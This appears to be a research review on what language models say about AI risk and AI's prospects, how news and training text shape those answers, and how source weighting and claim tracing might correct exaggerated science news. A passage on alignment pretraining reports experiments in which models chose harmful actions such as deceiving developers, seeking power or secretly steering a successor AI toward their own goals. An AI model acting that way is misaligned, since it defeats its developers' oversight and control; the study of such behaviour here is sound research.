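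When Kauk asked what would most likely cause a catastrophe, models named loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competition between companies or militaries in 10%. They almost never chose malicious use or accidents at careless organisations. The question's reference to permanent disempowerment may have encouraged this, since that is close to a definition of losing control. Because the question covered only catastrophes, the 88% doesn't mean that models consider loss of control the most likely harm from AI in general.

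Kauk used only one wording, in English, so the 10% may not be a belief in the sense used here. A model might imply a different figure if asked for the chance that humanity avoids such an outcome, and it might ignore the risk when drafting a company's ten-year plan.

### Overrating AI's prospects

Models also often recommend AI as a career, a subject to study and a business. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked for five ranked recommendations on questions such as which sectors to invest in. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study and startups to found, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

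Nobody can say how often AI should appear in such lists, so these figures don't show a bias. The prompts also asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

The next test compared the models' salary estimates with US Department of Labor records. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry, full-time status and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The gap was 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8), and all 11 models overestimated pay more for the AI jobs.

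In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles and left every other detail the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, although in the records the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. The title therefore raised estimates about 7% more than the records support (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073).

However, the records contain the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job, which can differ from what the employer paid. If employers exceed that rate by more for AI specialists than for other staff, part of what looks like error in the models' answers could be accurate.

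A test on education avoids this problem by using counts of qualifications. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates various US college programmes had awarded in a year. Relative to the true counts, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other kinds of computing (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because about a third of the programmes had awarded nothing that year and the gap fell to 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year.

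### How high hopes fit with a 10% risk

A model can predict high pay for AI specialists and a 10% chance of catastrophe without contradicting itself. The salary questions concerned recent years, while the catastrophe question had no time limit. A 10% chance of catastrophe still leaves a 90% chance that humanity avoids it. Both answers could also follow from assuming that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.

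A model can rate AI as beneficial overall and still rate its risks as serious. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) made models take sides on 107 disputed issues. All five models that answered the full set chose the position that AI is beneficial for society every time. They had only two positions to choose from, so a model that rated the benefits only slightly above the harms could have chosen "beneficial" every time. The models also favoured the "pro" side on most of the other issues.

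People also combine optimism with concern. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports both attitudes toward language models among the British public.

No known study has tested whether the models that most overestimate AI's prospects also give the highest risk estimates. If they do, an inflated view of AI's power might explain both. Kauk has published each model's estimates, so researchers could roughly compare them with the salary results, but 11 models would be too few for a firm conclusion.

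### Few measurements for other technologies

No known study has asked language models, experts and the public the same questions about the risks of nuclear power, gene editing or genetically modified crops. Such a comparison would be informative because experts and the public often disagree. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a survey of 375 laypeople and 46 experts about nanotechnology, in which disagreements between the two groups reflected differences in values as well as knowledge. The paper also notes marked disagreement over nuclear waste.

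Expertise in one field doesn't always carry over to another. *Consumer choices regarding genome-edited food crops* describes Japanese surveys from 2016 and 2017 that compared how molecular biologists, experts in other fields and the public viewed genome-edited crops. The experts in other fields rated the benefits much as the biologists did, but the risks much as the public did.

A model's answers about such crops could therefore hint at where it learned them. Answers close to the public's would be consistent with learning from news, while answers close to the biologists' would suggest learning from research papers. AI is a poor subject for this test because experts on it disagree so widely.

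The closest work on a range of technologies is Hussain, Mata and Wulff's *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024). They assembled people's ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI, and predicted the ratings from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software derives from large amounts of text to represent the meanings of words. Their success suggests that ordinary text contains information about what people fear. They did not ask a chatbot to rate these risks, but anyone who does could use their human ratings as a baseline.

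### What could explain the answers about AI

News is only one of several possible sources for what models say about AI. Each makes somewhat different predictions.

| Possible explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| News coverage | Models stress the same harms as the news, and their answers change as coverage changes |
| Published expert surveys | Estimates cluster near survey results, and models refer to surveys |
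| Fiction and online forums | Models stress machines that escape human control |
| Post-training | Estimates differ between developers, and between a model's versions before and after post-training |
| Question wording | Estimates change when the wording changes |

News coverage could explain the models' enthusiasm about AI's prospects, since most studies of earlier coverage found it favourable. It explains their answers about catastrophe less well, because only 7% of articles on AI's harms in the 27-country sample mentioned an existential risk. News stories also often describe deliberate misuse, which the models almost never chose as the cause of a catastrophe. But when asked about extinction, models presumably draw mostly on text about extinction, and that text may be mostly about loss of control, even in newspapers.

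News about AI became more fearful after the launch of ChatGPT, yet in Kauk's results newer models did not state higher risks than older ones. This is only a weak test of whether news coverage explains what models say, because even the oldest model in the sample came out six months after the launch, and few of the models can have learned only from text written before it.

Published surveys could explain why the estimates are so close together. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This count is crude, because a model might use these words for another reason or draw on a survey without mentioning it. The models didn't just repeat the results of the survey that used the same question, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They may have blended several published figures.

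Surveys and news are also hard to separate, because newspapers report survey results. A model could learn a figure from 50 news stories that all repeat the result of one survey, which would be the evidence root.

Stories about rebellious machines, forum discussions of them, and research papers on AI safety could all help explain why models emphasize loss of control. No known study has separated the influence of fiction or forums on models' risk estimates from that of other text.

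Kauk also raises the possibility that models are starting to judge their own abilities, which would fit the higher estimates from more capable models. But longer reasoning had only a small effect on the models' answers, and it would probably have had a larger one if they were working out the risk from evidence rather than recalling a figure from training.

### Post-training and question wording

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, provide the best evidence on post-training, although their scenarios concerned exams, health and business rather than technology risk. They asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. The score is

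skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For example, if a model gives 70% for success and 40% for failure, its skew is 70 − (100 − 40), or 10 points. Fourteen models had positive skews of between 4 and 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skews of −5 and −8 points.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism, but the score is better evidence of inconsistency. A model that overestimates the probability of whatever outcome the question mentions would also have a positive skew. If an optimistic model gave an even bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, its skew would be zero.

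The researchers also compared 11 models before and after post-training. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four of Meta's Llama models. Post-training can evidently change a model's probabilities a lot, and in different directions for different developers. If it affected answers to the catastrophe question this much, different developers' models would probably disagree more than they do, unless the companies train them to treat the subject similarly. Kauk tested only post-trained models, so the study can't show whether the 10% was there before post-training.

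Post-training might also contribute to models' enthusiasm about AI's prospects. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Human raters may reward answers that sound ambitious, and developers' instructions identify the model as an AI assistant.

The skew results also show that asking about failure instead of success changed what the models implied about the same event. An inconsistency of 10 points would be as large as an estimate of 10% itself, though the inconsistency may be smaller for unlikely events. Cho and Koshiyama also added single sentences of background, such as a founder's ten years of industry experience. In the two models tested, a favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10.

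Arguments in the prompt can have an even larger effect. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When they added one argument in favour, it opposed the law in 7% of answers. News that a chatbot retrieves could therefore change its answer about AI, even if news contributed little to the 10% figure it learned in training.

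### What happened when researchers trained models on news about AI harms

The closest experiment on news is *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024). The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news sites in 30 countries, and 19% of the articles mentioned a harm. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise each harm and write a neutral description of the technology involved. They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 and the open model Mistral 7B on these pairs to produce a harm when given a description.

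They tested the models on 514 descriptions held out of the training data. For comparison, they gave the same descriptions to two models they had not trained on the news, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B Instruct (a post-trained version of Mistral 7B). The table shows five of the ten categories of harm.

| Kind of harm | News | Mistral 7B trained on news | Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation and bias | 42% | 42% | 25% | 27% |
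| Economic, such as job losses | 10% | 14% | 33% | 25% |
| Privacy | 17% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Lack of regulation or accountability | 7% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Physical and digital, including existential threats | 5% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The version trained on news matched the news much more closely overall. Across all ten categories, about 27% of the harms from Mistral 7B Instruct would have to move to a different category to match the news, compared with about 10% for the news-trained version. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) gives an example from the same experiment. When asked for a harm from driverless cars, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B Instruct each mentioned drivers losing their jobs, while the news-trained version mentioned accidents.

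Gaps in news coverage can matter too. Allaham and colleagues point out that research on AI's harms discusses alienation and the loss of personal agency. Neither appeared in the news data, at least as a separate topic, or in the answers of the models trained on that data.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of news. Mistral 7B Instruct had been through post-training, but the version the researchers fine-tuned had not. They did not report which harms that version would have listed before fine-tuning, so post-training may account for part of the difference. Unlike pretraining, the fine-tuning also trained the models to do exactly what the test required.

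News coverage alone doesn't easily explain GPT-4's results. The model had presumably learned from a great deal of news, yet it listed economic harms two and a half times as often as they appeared in the articles and almost never mentioned a lack of regulation. The wording of the prompt could be partly responsible, because the researchers asked for a negative impact "of this technology", and weak regulation is not really an impact of a technology.

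None of this shows that news changes the probability a model assigns to a harm. A model could list job losses more often without assigning them a higher probability. Existential threats were also only part of a small category, so the experiment provides almost no information about the 10% estimate.

### What happened when researchers varied the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying the amount of text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.

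The other two versions were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly, for example by deceiving people or seeking power, while in the other they behaved well despite similar temptations.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the system's own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not the second.

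| Training text | Scenarios with related documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, and adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones. Random guessing between two actions would give 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% could partly reflect models that had no clear preference. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

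Some of the differences survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action in 34% of the first group of scenarios, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AI now chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary version did, so more frightening text in pretraining does not always produce a worse-behaved model.

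These results concern conduct, or at least choices between descriptions of it, rather than beliefs about risk. The researchers told the model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose what to do, but they did not ask how likely AI systems are to harm people. A model may have learned that assistants accept being shut down and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Documents in which an AI system considers deceiving its developers and decides against it might even make a model behave better and rate the danger higher.

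Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could ask them Kauk's question in several wordings. If the version trained on little text about AI gave a different probability from the ordinary version, that would be direct evidence that such text affects the risk a model states, though models this small might answer erratically. It wouldn't show whether news in particular had an effect, because the filter removed news, fiction, forum posts and research together. Testing that would require training more versions, each leaving out only one of these kinds of text.

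## Can weighting text by its source correct the skew?

If most of the text about a study repeats an exaggerated press release, a developer could try to give the study itself more weight. The developer could change the mix of training documents, for example by repeating research papers, or label each document with its source during training so that the model can learn how sources differ. The developer could also leave training alone and weight the pages that a chatbot retrieves when answering a question. No known study has tested any of these methods on exaggerated science news, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

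### Choosing and repeating training documents

In the data centre example, two research texts used "is associated with" and 38 press texts used "causes". If the corpus contains k copies of each research text, an ideal predictor in a neutral context gives the careful wording a probability of 2k/(2k + 38). Five copies of each raise this probability from 5% to 21%, and 19 copies raise it to 50%.

Repeating every research paper 19 times would take a lot of compute, and it would also repeat the exaggerated claims that many papers make. It wouldn't help with paywalled papers that the developer doesn't have.

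Developers more often select documents using software that scores their quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) included this method as a comparison. Keeping the top-scoring 70% of documents raised a model's average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning from 55.7 to 56.0. The gain was probably small because the same software had already filtered the corpus. The quality score doesn't measure whether a document exaggerates, so a well-written press release would presumably pass.

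### Labelling documents with their source

Unless texts are labeled by source, a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models made more errors with real news articles than with synthetic documents, perhaps because the real articles were similar in style.

In the main method that Gao and colleagues tested, the program puts the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document for the first 90% of training. It computes the penalty only on the document's own tokens, so the model can use the name as a clue but doesn't learn to predict it. For the last 10%, the program leaves out the names so that the model also works well on unlabelled text.

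A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with source labels on 160 billion tokens scored 56.7 on average across ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. This suggests that labels make training more efficient, but it doesn't show that they make models more truthful. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Labels raised the score on it from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8. With one training run per method and at most 1,000 questions, the rise could be due to chance.

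Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well as using the real name. The benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together rather than from the name's reputation. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. Writing a rating above each document may thus achieve little, though that study measured speed and general performance rather than the handling of false claims.

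The labels can also steer a model after training. On one test of common knowledge, the model trained by Gao and colleagues scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. A developer could similarly put the name of a careful source before a question about data centres.

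In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested labels on news, the material closest to press-release coverage. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent above each article. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes census figures, naming one country in the prompt and then another. The table shows how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

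| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped a little, and the web address alone provided most of the improvement in predicting news text. But this result is about location, which can change the correct answer to a question, such as which agency runs the census. A claim that data centres cause poor sleep doesn't become true because a newspaper printed it. Labels also couldn't make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one continent's news, the models predicted that continent's articles less well, with or without labels. Similarly, a "journal" label wouldn't help with a paper that isn't in the corpus.

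An earlier method labels individual documents so that a model can cite them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a small model on 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had its own identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

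When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. Placing it once, at the start or end of the document, mostly failed unless the model was also trained to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment tested only attribution, and a model can correctly cite a document that is wrong. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment doesn't show which source a model would cite for a claim found in a paper, a press release and 37 news stories.

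### Whether models learn which labels to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a label affects how much a model relies on a new claim. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, replacing the names with random aliases. Separate texts stated who each alias was, and each began with one of two meaningless tags.

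The stated identity always matched the questions and answers when it had the reliable tag, and never when it had the unreliable one. For example, if a text with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. The researchers then trained the model on new identities, some with each tag, but without questions and answers about them. Nothing in this second stage showed which identities were right, yet the model later relied more on those with the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

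Warnings may have had little effect in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues partly because their models had no earlier training in which texts with that warning turned out to be wrong.

A learned label can also mislead a model. In one version of the experiment, identities with the reliable tag were true for 95% of people, and those with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model then relied more on false identities with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. A model could likewise rely too much on an exaggerated press release because it came from a respected university.

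When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on identities with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, though training on all the data at once produced the expected order.

A more serious problem for science news is that the model could learn how reliable a tag was only from whether its texts agreed with the rest of the training data. In the data centre example, where press texts far outnumber research texts, a model might therefore learn to give more weight to texts with news labels and less to those with the journal's label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can look reliable because many texts repeat them.

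### How a retrieval system can rate its sources

Weighting at answer time doesn't require retraining the model, and developers can change the weights whenever a source improves or gets worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that estimates each source's reliability as well as weighting by it. The algorithm treats each source, such as a news site or a social media account, as a separate collection of documents.

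1. A language model answers a set of test questions separately for each source, using only that source's documents.
2. A checking program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know". Another program groups answers that have the same meaning.
3. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the algorithm adds up the weights behind each answer and treats the one with the highest total as correct.
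4. It estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match those treated as correct, leaving out "I don't know". The source's new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing or it reaches a set limit.

When a user asks a question, the algorithm checks the sources in order of reliability until four have given a supported answer. It then chooses the answer with the greatest total weight.

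Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True reliability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
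| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 36% | 45% | 63% | 63% |

The estimated weights worked almost as well as perfect knowledge, even when most sources were bad. But each bad source chose at random from nine wrong answers, so bad sources rarely agreed with one another, unlike news outlets that follow the same press release.

Suppose five news sites rewrite a university's press releases, and the journal papers form a sixth source. The releases match the papers on half of the test questions and exaggerate on the other half. In the first round, the five sites outvote the papers on every exaggerated claim, so the algorithm rates the sites as 100% reliable and the papers as 50%. This gives each site a weight of 6 × 1 − 1 = 5 and the papers a weight of 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2. Further rounds don't change these weights. Since the algorithm stops after four supported answers, it would use four of the news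 sites and never reach the papers.

Removing copies first would prevent the five sites from outnumbering the papers, but only if software recognised their articles as copies. One news account would then conflict with one paper, and the algorithm would have no basis for giving either more weight.

The method did fairly well on real sources. It estimated that 17.5% and 53.9% of two politicians' claims were true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact put the figures at 16.5% and 60.6%. There was plenty of news about these claims, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there are few sources to compare. New research on technology risk often has this problem.

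### What happens when the ratings are wrong

Hwang and colleagues also showed that source ratings can go wrong when the algorithm credits bad sources with answers the language model gave from memory. This happened for some questions in a test with one good source and four bad ones that covered few questions, after they switched off the program that checks answers against documents. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 49.0%, compared with 54.1% when the true reliability was known.

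*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ideal ratings of documents with imperfect ones from GPT-3.5. A model's attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt influences the processing of the rest. The method reduces these weights for low-rated documents in the parts of the model that contribute most to repeating false answers. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B four Wikipedia passages and one false document written like a news story. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

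| Use of the ratings | Ideal ratings | GPT-3.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% |
| State them in the prompt | 30% | 24% |
| Exclude low-rated documents | – | 27% |
| Reduce attention to low-rated documents | 37% | 31% |

Reducing attention using imperfect ratings therefore achieved about 70% of the gain achieved with ideal ratings. The 37% score with ideal ratings is suspiciously high, because the model scored only 33% with no false document. Deng and colleagues suggest that some false documents revealed the right answer by denying it, as in a statement that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

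Stating ratings in the prompt was the least effective way to use them, which fits other evidence that models respond poorly to stated reliability. Guo and colleagues found that two small models moved further towards a predictor's answer when told it was right 1% of the time than when told 5%. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trained models to use credibility labels instead, but Deng and colleagues got better results by adjusting attention.

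The benefit can also be tiny. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's TruthfulQA score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers.

### How much weight a rating justifies

Suppose a source always takes a position on a claim and is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. It supports a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio of its support is therefore r/(1 − r). If several sources support the claim,

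log O(H|reports) = log O(H) + Σ log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ))

O again stands for odds, and the sum has one term for each evidence root i. A source that rejects the claim contributes the same term with a minus sign, and a source with r = 0.5 contributes zero.

Suppose a university press release supports a claim that a technology causes a disease, and the claim's prior probability is 0.20, or odds of 0.25. If r = 0.90, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. If r = 0.67, the ratio is about 2.03 and the odds rise to 0.51, a probability of 0.34. The choice of r therefore determines whether a chatbot should consider the claim likely or unlikely.

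Both values of r could describe the same university. Suppose three-quarters of the statements in its releases are routine details, such as the number of participants, and 98% of these are right. The rest are causal claims, of which 67% are right. The site-wide rating is then 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.90. A system that used this rating for the causal claim would treat an exaggerated release as far stronger evidence than it is. Guan notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues had already identified a core limitation of site-wide ratings, which is that a source's reliability depends on the claim.

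Of British university releases on correlational research, 67% avoided exaggerated causal claims. That share is only a rough measure of accuracy, since an exaggerated claim may turn out to be true and many accurate releases make no causal claim. The rule is also a simplification, because a press office may not issue a release about a result it doesn't like.

Counting copies of a press release as separate original sources makes the error much larger. The table gives the probability that the claim is true when two news stories repeat the release.

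| Treatment of the three reports | r = 0.90 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| One evidence root | 69% | 34% |
| Three separate sources | 99% | 68% |

An independent study rated 0.80 that found no effect would cut the odds that the effect is real by a factor of 4. If the three reports all rest on the same evidence, the probability would fall to 36% for a release rated 0.90 and to 11% for one rated 0.67.

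### Objections to source ratings

Whoever sets the ratings gains influence over what chatbots tell people. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) chose the ratings themselves. They multiplied each document's relevance by a weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports and 0.50 for blogs. A press release would probably count as an organisation's report, so the weight on its claims would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 when an established newspaper copied them.

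In a test with ten medical queries, these weights only reduced the share of misleading documents in the top five results from 32% to 28%, and they increased it for two of the queries.

Developers could instead base ratings on checked samples, with a separate rating for each kind of claim, and publish the samples so that others could challenge them. The hand-coded health releases show that such checking is possible, but it would not settle every dispute, and even small differences in ratings can matter. In the example above, lowering the release's rating from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces the probability of the claim from 69% to 59%.

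Ratings could also exclude true reports from minor outlets. With 1,000 sources available, Hwang and colleagues' algorithm used fewer than nine per question on average. This lowered its accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%, but a local paper with a low rating would seldom be among those used, even if it were the only outlet that had investigated a battery fire.

Part of the reply is to reduce a source's influence instead of excluding it, which also gave more accurate answers in experiments by Deng and colleagues. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents by reliability, so lower-rated ones can still be selected. Under the weighting rule, an unknown outlet should start near r = 0.5, so that its report counts for little but isn't evidence against the claim. Independent reports can then add up. Two outlets rated 0.60 with separate evidence have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, slightly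 more than the 2.03 of the university release, which is rated 0.67.

Gaming is harder to prevent. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading documents the labels of more reliable source types, their system was less able to keep them out of the results. Hwang and colleagues point out that a hacker could use a trusted account to spread false claims before its rating fell. A company could also raise its own site-wide rating by publishing hundreds of accurate product details, then benefit from that rating when it called the product safe. Rating safety claims separately would block this last tactic, but it would not help if a newspaper rewrote the company's press release, unless the system traced the claim back to the release.

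## Can a news claim be traced to its study and checked?

Tracing a claim means following it back to its evidence root and comparing the two, whichever outlet printed it.

Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that ordinary automated fact-checking suits science news poorly. It sorts claims into true and false, whereas science journalism often changes a finding in subtler ways. Wright instead proposes finding two texts that discuss the same information and measuring how it changes from one to the other. Applied to a set of news reports, this becomes a procedure with five steps:

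1. Isolate the claim as a single sentence, such as "living near a data centre causes poor sleep".
2. Find the press release and the study behind it.
3. Group the reports by evidence root, since an automatic copy adds no evidence.
4. Compare the claim with the study on three points: how strong it is, which people or conditions it covers, and which caveats it includes.
5. Restate the claim at the strength the study supports, for example "in one study, people living near data centres slept worse, but the study could not show why".

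No known study has tested all five steps together on technology news, but researchers have measured several of them separately.

### Finding the study

News stories often don't link to the research they describe. In *Linking Health News to Research Literature*, Wang and Yu (2021) found that more than a quarter of the links in Reuters health stories were outdated, and many led only to a journal's home page. Of about 146,000 health press releases on EurekAlert!, only 27% had a link containing a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier.

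Wang and Yu built software that extracts the names of people, institutions and journals from a news story and searches PubMed, a database of more than 20 million biomedical papers, for the matching paper. It ranks papers higher if they were published close to the story's date. They tested it on 604 stories about 215 papers, which Sumner and colleagues had collected for their study of exaggeration. The top result was the right paper for 89% of the stories. A search modelled on the method of Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, found it for 32%. The story's opening text helped most, raising the score from 64% to 88% when added to the author and journal names.

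The software did even better on 37,600 press releases whose papers were already known, getting 97.2% right. Wang and Yu examined 25 of the apparent errors and found that 12 were not the software's fault. Ten of these releases covered two papers but linked to only one, and two linked to the wrong paper.

These tests were easier than ordinary use, because every story or release had a matching paper in PubMed. A system that traces technology news would also need to detect when no paper exists. Many engineering studies are also missing from PubMed. Wang and Yu suggested extending the method with CrossRef, which registers papers from all fields. Even if a system found the right paper 89% of the time, it would compare about one story in nine with the wrong paper unless it detected the mismatch.

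### Detecting what changed

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) introduced an early standard test for the comparison step. Its 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts come from the two hand-coded studies of university and journal releases. The release made a stronger claim than the abstract in 144 pairs, a weaker one in 113 and an equally strong one in 406.

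The best method tested graded the main sentence of each text separately, from no relationship to direct causation, and then compared the grades. Its macro-F1 score (the average F1 score across the three categories) was 0.61, while a program that always answered "equally strong" would score about 0.25. Comparing the two sentences directly scored 0.47. Direct causal claims were the hardest to judge, although they are the ones a checker most needs to get right.

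A report can change more than the strength of a claim. For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) collected 800 pairs of findings, each a sentence from a paper and its counterpart in a news story or tweet. People with a degree in a relevant subject labelled them for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. The table shows how often the report went further than the paper.

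| Change in the report | Biology | Computer science | Medicine | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 11.9% | 18.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| More certain | 31.9% | 43.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| More general | 53.5% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| More sensational | 43.8% | 39.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% |

The computer science column is the closest available measure of technology news, but it covers fewer than 170 pairs, includes tweets and leaves out press releases. Tweets were more general than the paper in 67% of pairs, compared with 43% for news stories.

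The labels are also unreliable. Agreement between labellers on causality was 0.21, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Labellers judged the causal claim in each sentence separately, so some of the changes in the table may reflect differences between labellers rather than between texts. Wührl and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to labellers who seemed more competent, but they could not remove it.

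Software trained on these labels scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for causality, certainty and generality. Three general-purpose language models given the same instructions as the human labellers scored lower, at most 0.46 for causality and 0.33 for the other two. Those models, including Llama 2, are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Zyskind found that models often reject their own overstatements in a separate check, which suggests that current ones may do much better. But even a capable model can't score well on a test whose human labels are inconsistent.

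### Counting evidence roots

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for the grouping step. It checks whether the pages cited for an answer's main claim have at least two evidence roots. Articles that republish the same press release or only paraphrase one another share a root. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as separate roots. A round-up stating that "multiple outlets report" something does not count as an additional root.

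This check is the third of six, and an answer's grade depends on the first check it fails. Zhao and colleagues applied the checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed Tencent's own correctness test.

| First problem found | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation for the main claim | 23 | 9% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 2% |
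| Several sources with one evidence root | 85 | 33% |
| Conflict between sources ignored | 32 | 13% |
| Sources combined or weighed badly | 27 | 11% |
| None | 85 | 33% |

A third of the correct answers therefore appeared to have more support than they had. The sample is small, mostly Chinese and from one product, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

To test whether models can make these judgments, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,160 examples. They started with real questions and search results, added documents where necessary, and rewrote the answers to contain a particular fault. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and lack of web clutter caught 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. The researchers then changed the formatting to match the surrounding pages, and the rule caught none.

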